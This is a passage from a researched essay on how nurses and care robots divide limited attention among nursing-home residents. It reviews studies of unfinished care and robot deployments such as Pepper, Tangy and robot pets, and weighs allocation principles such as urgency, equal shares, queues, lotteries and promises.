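So residents who need more physical help get more time, even if some nurses leave them until last. That doesn't mean they get enough. Neither study recorded who waited, and a resident who receives two hours of care every day could still be the last person up every morning.

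The time records fit the complaint rule better. In Trondheim, residents who had more than three hours of help a week from family or friends got about 18% more staff time than otherwise similar residents who had none. Only about 3% of residents were in this group, so the estimate is based on a few dozen people. In Finland, residents who received any such help during the study week got about seven more minutes of staff time a day. Both teams suggest that relatives may push for more care. But relatives may also visit more often when someone is dying or is sicker than the last assessment recorded, and the extra staff time would then be a response to need.

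The care a resident receives also depends on how disabled the other residents are. At the time of the Trondheim study, the city did not adjust a home's funding for its residents' level of disability. In homes where the average disability score was a tenth of a point higher, each resident got roughly 25 minutes less care a week than a similar person elsewhere. In the Finnish facilities, residents' characteristics, staffing and ownership together explained only 13% of the variation in care time. Local habits could explain some of the rest, but so could chance, because the facilities' own staff logged care for only 24 hours.

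There is very little evidence on whether staff give residents different amounts of time according to race or who pays for their care. Rostad, Xiang and White (2025), in *Methods for studying health disparities in U.S. nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies, 71 of which concerned race or ethnicity. They sorted the outcomes into five domains, which include infections and end-of-life care but not staff time. American research has instead documented disparities such as staff restraining Black residents more often than White ones, according to *Medicaid Payments and Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Alzheimer Disease Special Care*.

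Such gaps can arise because staff treat people differently within a home, or because some groups live in worse homes. Rivera-Hernandez and Kumar (2020), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Quality Measures for People With Alzheimer's Disease*, studied 1.4 million Americans with dementia and found that the differences lay mostly between facilities. But they looked at measures such as vaccination and pressure ulcers, not at how staff divide their time. The nearest evidence on payment compares homes by type of owner. Residents of private, for-profit facilities in Finland got 13 minutes a day less than similar residents of public ones, while residents of non-profit private homes in Trondheim got 30% more. Neither figure shows whether staff give residents of the same home different amounts of time because of who pays.

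### Residents with dementia

The evidence is mixed on whether residents with dementia are more likely to wait. Australian staff gave priority to residents who were likely to fall and to those with delirium, a sudden confusion that people with dementia are prone to. One manager said that when a urinary infection made a resident delirious, a worker had to sit with her, which left three staff instead of four for everyone else.

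Norwegian staff described the opposite. *Moral distress* (Midtbust, Gjengedal and Alnes, 2022) analysed interviews with 20 nurses and enrolled nurses at four facilities. They said that time pressure affected bedridden residents with severe dementia particularly badly. One nurse was supposed to guide residents in feeding themselves, but she fed them because it was quicker. Staff rearranged their work so that someone was always with a dying resident, but they had little time for the same person in the preceding weeks.

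These accounts are compatible if staff respond less to dementia itself than to the trouble it could cause in the next hour. A confused resident who can walk may fall or wander into someone else's room, whereas one who cannot leave her bed is quiet. The Trondheim records fit this explanation. Worse cognitive impairment went with more time for physically abler residents, by up to 15% for each point on the scale, but with less time for the most disabled, by up to 8%. Døhl and colleagues could not tell whether the second group got less time because they could not express their needs or because washing and dressing someone is quicker when she cannot take part.

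Other data qualify these findings. In Finland, Pesonen and colleagues found that cognitive impairment made no difference once they allowed for physical functioning and other factors. *Factors associated with formal and informal resource utilization in nursing home patients*, a Norwegian study, notes that time records may miss some of the care of bedridden patients who need two staff, so these patients may get more care than the figures show. Staff may also spend little time on disturbed behaviour. Among the 205 nursing home residents with dementia in *Identifying central behavioral and psychological symptoms associated with care time*, staff spent a median of under three minutes a day on such symptoms.

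### How patients see it

Patients often notice when nurses move them down the queue. *What are the reasons for unfinished nursing care* (Chiappinotto, Coppe and Palese, 2022) quotes a man on an Italian surgical ward who said that once you are stable, nurses "put you a little further back" because someone else needs them more. They had come running during his first five days, when he couldn't move. Another patient said that nurses told her to wait because there were other emergencies. Both understood that patients at greater clinical risk came first, and the man at least seemed to accept it.

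Others in the study were less forgiving. One woman thought nurses found it convenient to leave things undone, and a man complained that his nurse was at the door before he had finished speaking. Chiappinotto and colleagues suspect that some of the patients' explanations repeated excuses they had heard from nurses. All 23 patients were also well enough to give an interview and about to go home, so the sample leaves out the people with the most to lose when care is left undone.

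When some residents have to wait, it can be unpleasant for the others too. A Dutch nursing home nurse told Kieft and colleagues that residents sense at once when a nurse is in a hurry, and that the restlessness spreads to others.

### What a robot could take from this

None of these studies involved a robot, so whether their findings apply to one is open to argument. A rule isn't justified just because staff follow it, and some of these rules stem largely from fear of blame. A robot can't lose its job, but the home that runs it still has to protect its reputation and answer to a regulator. Its managers could set the robot to favour residents whose families complain, and might consider this good service. The robot could also reward persistence without anyone intending it. If it counts each press of a button as a new request, a resident who presses ten times will seem ten times as needy as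 one who presses once.

The best reason to study staff's habits before replacing them is that staff know their residents. An Australian care worker knows who likes to get up first, and which bell belongs to someone who might fall while trying to reach the toilet alone. Finnish nurses said they could tell when residents they knew were thirsty or needed the toilet, even if the residents couldn't say so. This knowledge matters in hospitals too. *Reasons influencing the nurses' prioritization process while preventing and managing delirium* (Sist, Ugenti and colleagues, 2024) describes how 56 Italian nurses said they would care for a confused 84-year-old woman. One said her priorities would depend on whether she was meeting the patient for the first time or had known her for three weeks.

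This familiarity may help Vera more than any of the eight rules, since a carer who knows her will bring the drink without being asked. A new robot lacks it, as does an agency nurse on her first shift, and Australian staff worried about agency nurses for that reason. Regular staff could write down that Vera drinks more if the cup is on her left, but they would find it harder to describe how she looks when she is thirsty. A system trained on their past decisions might learn some of this knowledge, but also their habit of going first to whoever complains.

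The Australian sequence of decisions also helps in working out what a robot should do after it has chosen which resident waits. Software could take over asking everyone who rings what they need, because it can talk to them all at once, although Vera still couldn't answer. It would also be less likely than staff to forget a postponed task. One nurse described forgetting a resident's blood glucose check while she dealt with a delirious patient and two dressings.

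The robot in the lounge cannot take Peter to the toilet, so it delegates the job to a carer, who may never come, as the focus group warned. If the robot closes Peter's request as soon as it has sent the alert, its records will show that he got help even though he is still sitting in his chair. It should keep the request open until someone arrives, and alert a second carer if the first does not respond.

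A robot would differ most from the Finnish nurses in how it relinquishes care. The nurses dropped care by unspoken agreement, and their managers did not find out. A robot can list every request it abandoned during a shift, with the resident's name and the time. Managers would then know that Joan had gone without her conversation again. Staff may not welcome this list, especially if it also records the alerts they were too busy to answer.

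## What have robots in care homes and hospitals shown about competing claims?

Care robots in use have rarely had to choose between residents, because staff or researchers have nearly always chosen for them. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes, published between 2006 and 2022. Most were about whether a robot was effective or what people thought of it. None was designed to examine how residents shared a robot, so the evidence on sharing comes from interview remarks and details of how sessions ran.

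### Who got the robot

A few deployments are more informative than the rest. *Exploring Human-Robot Interaction with the Elderly* (Carros, Meurer and colleagues, 2020) describes group sessions with Pepper in a German care home. *Employing Socially Assistive Robots in Elderly Care (longer version)* (Macis, Perilli and Gena, 2023) summarises trials of Tangy, a robot that runs bingo games. *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives* (Ahlin and Mann, 2025) follows a robot seal called Stella in an Austrian hospital. *Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 11 Australian care staff who had used robot pets or Nao, a small programmable humanoid. *Distributed agency in HRI* describes a remote-controlled robot that simulated watering the plants in a home for people with dementia.

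| Robot and setting | Source | People and duration | What it did | Who got its time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper, German care home | Carros and colleagues | 6 of 119 residents; 20 sessions in 10 weeks | Led songs, exercises and quizzes | Residents without dementia who could hear it | Two researchers |
| Tangy, bingo trials | Macis and colleagues | Players without dementia or hearing problems; no duration given | Called numbers and helped players | Players who pressed a button | The players and the robot |
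| Stella, Austrian dialysis unit | Ahlin and Mann | 12 beds; 29 days of observation | Responded to stroking and brushing | One patient | Staff, then the patient |
| Robot pets and Nao, Australian care homes | Yuan and colleagues | Six organisations; one month to five years of use | Comforted residents or led activities | Residents who staff thought would benefit | Staff |
| Plant-watering robot, dementia home | *Distributed agency in HRI* | 15 residents; 3 days | Moved between plants | Whoever was in the common room | Researchers |

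In the German home, the researchers chose six residents without dementia. One, a 91-year-old man, could not understand Pepper's voice even with his hearing aid and soon dropped out. The Tangy trials also left out people with dementia or poor hearing. These choices are reasonable for a first test, but we can learn little from these trials about residents like Vera, who cannot ask for anything.

Staff who own a robot choose more freely who uses it. One Australian therapist told Yuan and colleagues that his home asks new residents about their favourite animals and doesn't offer robot cats to people who hate animals. A member of staff at another organisation used a Nao robot with residents who spoke no English and must have been very lonely. She programmed it with songs in their languages, and some residents became quite emotional. She gave the robot's time to the people least able to ask for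 it, which is the opposite of going first to whoever complains.

Fear also affects who gets a robot's time. *Can a humanoid social robot stimulate the interactivity of cognitively impaired elderly?* found that nursing home residents who interacted less with a humanoid called Nadine were probably afraid of it. Fear can pass, so although it seems right to leave frightened people alone, a robot that stopped approaching residents after one refusal could exclude some who would later want its company. The German home's former manager remembered a resident who left the restaurant when Pepper first visited. Two years later she was in the group and wanted to stay in it permanently.

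Trinity Village, a care home in Ontario, assigned one social robot to each of its five living areas, according to the Ontario Long Term Care Association's *Life in Long Term Care*. This stops one area from monopolising the robots, but does not settle how the residents of each area should share theirs.

### Taking turns

Some robot activities don't require people to take turns. In each German session, Pepper demonstrated exercises for about 20 minutes, and everyone in the semicircle could copy it at once. The quizzes did require turns because players had to see the tablet on Pepper's chest. Pepper could not tell where it was in the room, so a researcher moved it from one person to the next. A second researcher, sitting at the back with a laptop, could make Pepper invite a particular resident to play.

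Pepper often failed to understand speech when several people talked at once or when the speaker faced away from it. The researcher then typed what the resident had said into the laptop, and Pepper responded as if it had heard. Without that help, the robot would probably have given more of its responses to residents who spoke clearly and waited for silence. Speech recognition has improved since 2020, so a newer robot may have less trouble, but a home should test it with a noisy group before relying on it.

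Residents who share a robot may also have to move at its pace. A review by Yuan and colleagues describes a study by Hebesberger and colleagues in which a robot accompanied walking groups of people with dementia. Staff normally adjust the route and speed to how residents are doing that day, and some residents walk faster than others. The robot had a fixed route and could not easily change speed, so staff had to follow it. A speed that suits most of a group can still be too fast for some members, though the review doesn't report who fell behind.

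Tangy comes closest to responding to competing requests by itself. In its bingo games, each player has a card and a button that raises a reflective triangle on the table. Tangy detects the triangle with infrared and drives over to help. It can check the card and tell the player whether she has won. Macis and colleagues report that every game succeeded and that the robot got players talking to one another. They describe the participants as "over 60 fluent English users", which could refer to their number or their age. One trial involved seven residents of a long-term care home. The Canadian Frailty Network's *User Studies with Intelligent Assistive Robots and Elder Residents* lists planning and scheduling among the project's topics. The Toronto team later modeled how several robots could divide a day's activities.

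The button makes asking easy for people who can press it and know they need help. Macis and colleagues note that some players needed help to identify their problem. They don't explain what Tangy did when two triangles were up at once, which matters most for a robot on a ward. If it went to the first triangle it saw, players at one end of the table might always have been helped first. This hardly matters in bingo, because the wait is short and players aren't asking for a drink or help getting to the toilet.

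An American care home divided the work at bingo the other way round. According to an article in Time for Kids, a robot called Stevie read out the numbers for everyone, which freed an activities assistant to help individual players. Stevie's engineers had expected residents to want it for chores, but residents wanted it to stay and keep them company. Keeping one resident company may make the next wait much longer than fetching a drink would.

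### Residents who would not share

The clearest conflicts between residents involve robot pets. One therapist told Yuan and colleagues that residents take ownership of the pets and "fight over" them. Another worker said that when an area has only one, staff have to take it from one resident to give it to the next. A care manager said that when Paro, a furry robot seal, was taken away to be wiped down between residents, the residents became anxious about where it was going and felt protective towards it. Yuan and colleagues also mention a Swedish case from a study by Thunberg and Ziemke, in which two residents grew attached to a home's only robot cat and were upset that they couldn't both have it. Staff borrowed a second one from another facility.

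A nursing home worker quoted in *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care* likewise described a resident who would not let anyone else have the robot cat, so the home was trying to get more. Staff saw these conflicts and told researchers about them later, but nobody counted them, so we don't know how often they happen. The reports are still fairly credible, because many of the Australian interviewees were enthusiastic about robots and had little reason to invent problems.

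None of the Australian staff described residents fighting over Nao. Two said people soon lost interest in it, in one case within five or ten minutes, but could spend hours with a robot cat. Some residents with dementia believed the cats were alive. Residents can easily share a robot that bores them, but they compete for it more as they come to like it. They could grow fond of a talking robot too, since one woman in the German group told a carer that Pepper had become like a friend to her. If Joan feels the same way about the robot in the lounge, she will mind more when it leaves to help someone else.

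Staff responded to the quarrels by using the pets with one resident at a time or by asking for more of them. Yuan and colleagues recommend that homes buy enough for every resident who needs one, if they can afford it. This is plausible for the cheaper robot cats but less so for Paro, which costs about $6,000. Most homes could not afford to do the same with large mobile robots.

### An audience instead of a queue

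Patients on the dialysis unit did not compete for Stella, a robot seal. They spent about four hours attached to a machine, always in the same bed, with three others in the room. Only one of them, a 75-year-old whom Ahlin and Mann call Frau Hermann, used the robot. She brushed its fur and said she had fallen in love with its eyes. Five days after the researcher watched this, a nurse reported that Frau Hermann no longer wanted the seal because she was embarrassed. Another nurse said the other patients had been shaking their heads.

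Years later a doctor gave a second reason, recalling that Frau Hermann's new partner had told her she wasn't a baby. The nurses' explanation is better documented because they gave it at the time. Whichever explanation is right, she lost something she enjoyed even though no other patient wanted it. A count of requests would have shown no demand for Stella on the unit, so a manager could have concluded that nobody there would benefit from the robot.

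The way staff offered the robot may also have kept demand low. The psychologist who had obtained Stella asked the head nurse to find other users. The head nurse, who objected to the robot on moral grounds, jokingly asked one man whether he needed a cuddle. He joked back and declined. Another nurse told Frau Hermann that she didn't need the robot.

Moving Stella, the robot seal, between patients would have been slow in any case. Before using it, a patient had to have a swab test for antibiotic-resistant bacteria and wait for the result. Nurses then disinfected the seal and put an extra sheet under it. A robot that several patients touch can't simply go to whoever wants it next, because every change of patient makes work for a nurse.

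### Do robots free staff time?

Supervising a robot takes time that staff could spend with residents. In the German home, two researchers ran each of the 20 sessions, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes, so the sessions took 30 to 40 hours of their time, not counting preparation. The home's own carers came less often after the third session and used the time to talk with or help other residents. Carros and colleagues attribute this to growing trust in the robot, but the carers could leave because the university had supplied two people to stay.

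Other homes had to find those people among their own staff. According to the review by Yuan and colleagues, a group activity with Zora, a version of Nao, needed two carers, one to operate the robot and one to look after the residents. Wright's ethnography of Pepper in Japan found that homes often had only one carer available for recreation and would need to hire more if they used such robots widely. During the pandemic, carers in another study often pushed a heavy robot long distances between residents' rooms. Staff who used the walking-group robot compared it to another patient with dementia, who needed continuous care.

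Care homes have been asking for more independent robots for years. The World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018) reports that about 500 Japanese homes were using Pepper, and that some workers found it hard to set up and wanted it to move around by itself. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) describes a visit to a Japanese facility where Pepper led an exercise class while a human handler did the same movements beside it. The robot seems to have saved little or no time there, but this was one class with a discontinued robot, and it doesn't show how much human help newer models need.

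The care that residents miss while staff supervise a robot depends on what the staff would otherwise be doing. Suppose two carers spend an hour running a robot session for eight residents. Each resident gets an hour of entertainment in company. In that hour, the carers could instead give each resident 15 minutes alone with one of them, or help residents who never attend groups. Joan might prefer the 15 minutes. If the carers would have spent the hour running an ordinary exercise class anyway, residents miss much less.

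Some robots seem to need little help. In *The use of a humanoid robot for older people with dementia* (2024), most participants could play games with a robot called Adam independently. It crashed, misheard people and once mistook a camel for a deer, which confused or worried some participants but did them no lasting harm. However, researchers were watching, so the study doesn't show how residents would manage alone with the robot. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a review of 69 studies, found that 27 relied on researchers, staff or relatives to help people use the robot. Only a few compared more help with less. Two got better results with less staff involvement and three with more, so it isn't clear that a home could withdraw its staff without losing some of the benefit.

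Giving residents equal turns with a robot can leave them with less attention overall, if one person's use of it frees a carer for everyone else. One Australian therapist described an agitated resident who wandered and needed a worker with her constantly. Nothing calmed her until staff gave her a robot cat, which she sat and patted all day. The worker could then spend that time with the other residents. The cat appears to have saved more staff time than most humanoid robots have. Had staff shared it out equally, the resident might have needed one-to-one care again.

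The largest study of staffing is more favourable to robots, but it doesn't settle whether they save staff time. Stanford University (2026) reports that adopting robots raised the employment of care workers in Japanese nursing homes by 28% and made it easier to keep staff. The study used regional differences in subsidies as a natural experiment, which is better evidence than a simple comparison of homes with and without robots. More staff could mean more attention for residents, but the employment figure alone doesn't show this, because employment could also have risen if robots created work or the homes took in more residents.

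### Fears and inferences

Many of the conflicts people discuss have not happened yet. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022), German researchers asked 16 nurses and eight patients and relatives about a planned robot arm that would help turn and hold bedridden patients. Nurses feared that fetching, operating and documenting it would create more work. A relative worried that the nurse would communicate with the robot instead of the patient. Participants also asked how to share a scarce robot fairly. One nurse expected employers to press staff to use the robot because it had been expensive, which would give patients its time whether or not they needed it. None of these people had worked with the robot or received care from it.

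Professionals in *The expected benefits of using social robots* thought that a robot could save them time by reminding residents about medication and answering repeated questions, but these hopes are also untested. A robot's reminder may well save staff a walk to a resident's room, but someone may still need to check that she took the tablets. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 104 older people in South Korea who lived in the community, not in care homes. Of these, 29.8% feared that robots would mean fewer visits from people.

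Researchers have inferred other conflicts from what they saw or heard. Yuan and colleagues conclude in their review that running robots may take carers' attention away from residents. Staff complaints about workload support this, and some carers said they should be looking after residents instead. But nobody tracked the residents outside the room to find out what they missed. In their interview study, Yuan and colleagues ask how staff should decide who gets a robot pet, and for how long, when several residents are attached to it. They suggest that homes may need rules, partly so that staff don't have to make these choices alone, but they don't propose an order of priority.

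Video-call robots may create a further conflict, because relatives outside the home can also claim the robot's time. *Living with a robot at home* describes a family member in Canada who called through a robot while a worker was caring for the resident. The worker protected the resident's privacy, the relative thanked the staff afterwards, and everyone seems to have been pleased. On a busier shift, though, such calls could give more of the robot's time, and perhaps the staff's, to residents with attentive families. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* reports that some staff were discouraged from using the robot after residents became agitated following calls. If they then used it less with everyone, other residents would miss calls because of one resident's bad experience.

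In hospitals, too, competition between deliveries mostly has to be inferred. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions TUG, which carries items between departments, and Moxi, which brings supplies to nurses. Two wards could easily need the same robot at once, and a patient on one of them would then wait longer for a test result or a dressing. Moscow's count of its robots' deliveries doesn't show whose deliveries were late.

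### What the studies did not record

The accounts of these deployments do not include how many minutes of the robot's time each resident received, or how many requests staff refused. Carros and colleagues filmed every session and could have timed each person's turn at the quiz, but their published findings concern how people felt about Pepper and whether they could use it. In the plant-watering study, researchers recorded how many residents were present in each of 27 situations, from one to seven, but being in the same room as a robot is a very loose measure of getting its attention.

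The best attempt at recording time spent with robots comes from a trial of robot pets, *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*. Staff in four homes filled in a calendar for four months and logged 516.3 hours of use. Interactions lasted 3.9 hours on average and ranged from 15 minutes to a whole day and night. Staff made entries on only 109 of a possible 480 days, and about four residents used the pets on each of those 109 days.

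Even these figures don't show how many minutes each resident spent with a pet. If four residents a day had each used one for 3.9 hours, the total over 109 days would be about 1,700 hours, more than three times what staff logged. Staff may have entered a group session only once or left out some of the times. Like the questionnaires on unfinished care, the averages also hide differences between residents, so they don't show how evenly residents shared the pets.

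Refusals are harder to study than minutes of attention because a resident may never ask. Frau Hermann stopped asking, and some residents in other homes may not have known that they could ask. In the German home, Mrs SL, who was not part of the group, came to one session because she wanted to watch Pepper. The researchers did not report how many others would have liked to come.

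## Which principles could decide who comes first?

A home that lets software choose which resident to help first has to decide in advance what that choice will be based on. Philosophers and doctors have argued about such principles for decades, mostly over who should get organs, vaccines and intensive care beds. Researchers do not appear to have tested these principles on a robot that several residents share, so the case for each one rests on argument.

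Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assessed eight principles in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* and concluded that none was enough by itself. They call a principle insufficient if it ignores something that matters, and flawed if it gives weight to something that doesn't. An insufficient principle can still be part of a good system, but a flawed one spoils any system that includes it.

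Some of their principles have little use in a care home. Saving the most lives is rarely relevant when a robot must choose between bringing one resident a drink and chatting with another. Their preferred system gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment, which doesn't help a robot choose between residents of 84 and 91. They also meant it only for life-saving treatment that is always scarce. In a pandemic they would also favour some people who are useful to others, such as workers who make vaccines. Applying that idea to residents would mean judging them by how useful they still are to others.

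The table lists eight principles a care robot could follow. Some determine the order in which residents get help, and others determine how much help each resident gets. Moradi and colleagues similarly distinguish prioritising care, which is how nurses organise their work, from rationing it, which leaves some patients with less benefit than they could have had.

| Principle | Instruction to the robot | What it settles |
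|---|---|---|
| Greatest urgency | Go to the resident whose loss is growing fastest | Order |
| Greatest benefit per minute | Go where a minute of robot time does the most good | Order |
| Priority to the worst off | Give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is | Order |
| Equal shares | Give each resident the same amount of time over a set period | Amount |
| Guaranteed minimum | Make sure each resident gets a set amount, whatever others ask for | Amount |
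| First come, first served | Go to whoever has waited longest | Order |
| Turns or lottery | Visit residents in a cycle, or pick one at random | Order |
| Promises | Go to the resident who was told to expect a visit now | Order |

### Urgency, benefit and the worst off

The argument for helping the resident with the most urgent need first is that the others lose less by waiting. Peter may wet himself if he waits ten minutes, but the same delay would do Joan very little harm. Emergency departments work roughly this way.

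A call's urgency depends partly on when the resident makes it, so ranking calls by urgency can penalise people who ask early. Suppose Peter asks for the toilet early because he walks slowly, while his neighbour Tom always leaves it until he is desperate. The software ranks Tom's call higher, and the carer goes to him. Peter is left waiting until he is desperate too, and learns to ask later next time. Persad and colleagues make a similar objection to giving organs to the sickest patients first, because patients then receive treatment only after their prospects have worsened. A home can reduce the problem by ranking calls according to when harm will start and how long the help will take, which would move Peter's call up the list because he walks slowly.

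The robot's time is limited, so a home that wants to do as much good as possible should have it first help the residents who benefit most per minute. But some residents take longer to help with everything. Suppose Vera has had a stroke and so needs 15 minutes of prompting to finish a drink, while another resident needs three. The drink does each of them the same amount of good, but Vera's benefit per minute is only a fifth as large, so she would come last at every drinks round.

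Persad and colleagues discuss a related objection to quality-adjusted life-years, which multiply years of life by a score for their quality. On one British scale, ten years with moderately impaired mobility count as 8.5 years in perfect health, although the person living them may value them as much as anyone else would.

Someone who favours benefit per minute can fairly reply that the extra 12 minutes for Vera come from other residents, who matter too. This is a good reason to give some weight to how long help takes. But Björk (2026), in *Prioritising time for communication in healthcare*, argues that patients who have cognitive disorders or speak another language should get more time to reach the same goals as everyone else. He is writing about conversations between patients and health professionals, but his reasoning extends easily to giving a resident a drink.

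Giving priority to the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, also protects people like Vera. Who it puts first depends on what "worst off" means. Persad and colleagues distinguish between having little now and having had little over a whole life. A care home could add another measure, having had little attention lately. Joan is not ill, but she has had no visitors this week, so on that measure she may be the worst off in the lounge.

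This principle goes wrong when the priority is absolute. Ruth, for example, might have arthritis that hurts all day and want a second cushion. She is worse off than Peter in almost every way, but it would be absurd to delay calling a carer for Peter until she had her cushion. Persad and colleagues accept that a large benefit to someone better off can outweigh a slight benefit to someone worse off. They quote the economist Amartya Sen's remark that justice does not specify how much more a deprived person should get. They don't say how large the benefit must be, so a programmer has to choose a number without their guidance.

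### Equal shares and a guaranteed minimum

Organs can't be divided among patients, so, as Persad and colleagues point out, treating people equally means giving them equal chances of receiving one. Robot time is easy to divide, so a home with 12 residents and a robot that works six hours a day could give each resident 30 minutes. Anyone could check the result by timing the robot, and residents whose families complain would get no more time than the others.

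A robot can divide its attention equally and still give each resident far too little. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. On this view, a robot that helped nobody would be perfectly fair to residents with equal claims. Any duty to meet residents' needs must therefore rest on something other than fairness in Broome's sense.

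The residents' claims are also unequal. One resident may dislike robots and want none of her 30 minutes, while Vera could use an hour. Health systems usually take equal treatment to mean something other than equal minutes. *Sustainability principle for the ethics of healthcare resource allocation* describes it as equal priority for equal claims, where the claims depend on need and expected benefit. Letting residents give up minutes they don't want would help, but Vera cannot ask for the freed minutes.

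A robot could guarantee everyone a minimum amount of time, which preserves some equality, and give the rest of its time to people who need more. Björk argues that health professionals should give every patient a basic amount of time for communication, even if this takes time from other medical tasks, and allocate further time by healthcare need. One of his reasons is that hospitals make time for informed consent because they care about patients' autonomy, so to be consistent they should also make time for patients' own questions. Another is that patients who never get time to talk may stop trusting staff, and rebuilding trust takes longer than keeping it.

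This argument doesn't quite justify Joan's conversation. Björk's minimum covers understanding one's condition, taking part in decisions and asking questions. He thinks the priority of emotional support depends on the situation, and he treats connecting as human beings mainly as an attitude that staff can show during other work. A nurse can do this while changing a dressing, but a robot that politely fetches Joan's water isn't keeping her company. A minimum for company therefore needs its own justification. The best one is that without a minimum, some residents would get company only when the home was quiet.

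The size of the minimum determines how much time the robot has left for everything else. In a home with 30 residents, 15 minutes a day for each takes seven and a half hours, so a robot that works eight hours a day has half an hour left. One 30-minute visit a week for each resident takes 15 of the robot's 56 weekly hours and leaves 41. Björk suggests giving patients' questions and other autonomy-related goals as much time as informed consent takes, but he admits that this ratio is arbitrary.

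A minimum of robot time could also give managers an excuse to cut staff time. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) says robots should complement human care, not replace it. A home that agrees should set a separate minimum for human contact.

### Queues, turns and promises

*First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum, 2020) argues that waiting has no moral weight in itself, although first come, first served seems fair to most people who have stood in a queue. The paper imagines a government that announces it will distribute a scarce flu drug and publish the criteria at the end of the week. Frightened people start queuing at once, but the paper argues that queuing does not entitle them to the first doses.

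On their account, queue-jumping is wrong because it breaks a reasonably fair rule that other people are following. A shopper with two items wrongs you by pushing in front of you, but not by using the express checkout, even though they leave before you either way. A care home could have a similar express option for urgent or very quick requests, provided that residents know about it.

Persad and colleagues reject first come, first served because in practice it favours people with money, information and connections. In a care home, it favours residents who can reach the call button. John and Millum answer this kind of objection by defending queues only among people in similar circumstances, where a queue works much like a fair lottery. Peter and Vera's circumstances differ because Peter can ask for help and Vera can't. The home can partly correct for this by starting Vera's wait when her drink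 is due. That doesn't help with needs that nobody foresaw, and a strict queue would still make Peter wait behind three people who want magazines.

Not all ethicists agree that whoever comes first should be served first. Haustein and Jox have proposed "last come, first served" for a mental health centre. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, call the idea original but think it has the same difficulties as other rules that experts deduce from principles. The same criticism would apply to a rule that a robot maker wrote for a care home it had never visited.

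Lotteries need almost no information about residents and leave little room for favouritism. Persad and colleagues include them in their own system, mainly for choices between people with roughly equal claims. A lottery between Peter and Joan would be silly, since Joan would win half the time. Lotteries also work badly when the same people compete every day. Suppose ten residents would like a chat and the robot has time for one of them a day. If it picks at random, each resident has a 23% chance of getting no chat in two weeks (0.9¹⁴). If the residents take turns instead, everyone gets one within ten days.

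Turns also suit the cases that Herlitz describes, in which neither person has the greater need but their needs are not equal either. The robot can go to one today and the other tomorrow without having to decide whose need is greater. If a resident is asleep or in the bath when her turn comes, she should keep her place until the robot can see her.

A promise gives one resident a claim that others with the same need lack. Suppose the robot told Joan this morning that it would visit at three. At three, another lonely resident asks for a chat. They would enjoy a visit equally, but Joan turned down the singing group to wait for hers. The German Ethics Council holds that only people can bear responsibility. The promise is therefore the home's, and Joan can fairly blame the home if the robot doesn't come.

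Writers on scarce care seldom discuss promises. John and Millum come closest, arguing that someone who has accepted a place in a fair enough queue has a right not to lose it to a person who pushes in. This right has limits. If Peter falls at two minutes to three, Joan must wait. Confident residents might also book the robot for the whole week before others think of asking. The home can limit how far ahead anyone may book and have the robot say "about three, unless someone needs urgent help". If the robot then fails to come, Joan should be next.

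### Nursing codes and the ethics of care

Professional codes commit nurses to everyone in their care but give little help in choosing between two people. The German Ethics Council quotes the 2012 code of the International Council of Nurses, which lists four responsibilities: promoting health, preventing illness, restoring health and relieving suffering. The code also requires respect for dignity. A German charter for people who need long-term care adds rights to self-determination, privacy and care suited to their needs and background. In the lounge, Peter's dignity, Vera's health and Joan's loneliness all seem to fall under these duties.

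Nursing ethics rules out some reasons for making a person wait. *Ethics of Care in Nursing* describes its justice tradition as equitable care for everyone, regardless of race, religion or social status. That still leaves many possible orders. Hackman and colleagues found that the Finnish nurses had no support in deciding whose care to put first, and recommend that managers and nurses write a policy together. Research offers limited help. Eklund Saksberg, Bielsten and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 21 Swedish nurses for *Nurses’ priority-setting for older nursing home residents during COVID-19*, noted that little was known about how nursing home nurses prioritise.

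Writers in the ethics of care raise the more basic objection that care doesn't come in units. This tradition began with feminist philosophers such as Carol Gilligan and focuses on relationships and particular situations rather than general rules. In their review of humanoid robots, Yuan and colleagues use the political theorist Joan Tronto's version, in which good care has four elements: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and finding out how the person experienced the help. A system that allocates minutes of care may meet needs competently but do none of the other three.

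Such a system would miss some of the care that happens during physical tasks. The German Ethics Council gives the example of helping someone from bed into a wheelchair, which is also an occasion to explain, calm and reassure. Conversation is even harder to divide. If the robot breaks off three conversations with Joan after five minutes each, she has not had the equivalent of a 15-minute talk.

The objection is right about minutes, but a carer who believes in the ethics of care still has to leave one resident to help another. Tronto also regards ignoring others as a moral evil, so a carer who is so absorbed in Joan that she forgets Vera fails by Tronto's standard. The ethics of care is more useful for deciding what to divide than for deciding who comes first. The home could allocate whole visits instead of minutes, protect them from trivial interruptions, and ask afterwards whether they helped.

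### From one liver to fifty requests a shift

Some principles work better for small, repeated decisions than for life-and-death ones. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first because it seems to assume that scarcity is temporary. If a surgeon gives a liver to the patient who is sickest today, someone with a slowly progressing disease may end up worse off later. This rejection is controversial even for organs. *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010) replies to two philosophers, Kerstein and Bognar, who support putting the sickest first. Persad and colleagues grant that the principle makes sense when scarcity is temporary. A robot is free again within minutes, so urgency looks like a better guide for it than for a transplant surgeon.

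This depends on whether the robot can meet every request. Suppose it can handle 40 requests a shift. If residents make 35, everyone gets help by the evening, and urgency affects only how long they wait. If they make 50, ten requests go unmet every day, and a robot that ranks them only by urgency will keep dropping conversations and walks. The shortage is then as permanent as the shortage of donor livers, although each unmet request does much less harm. The surveys of unfinished care suggest that staff in many homes are already in this position.

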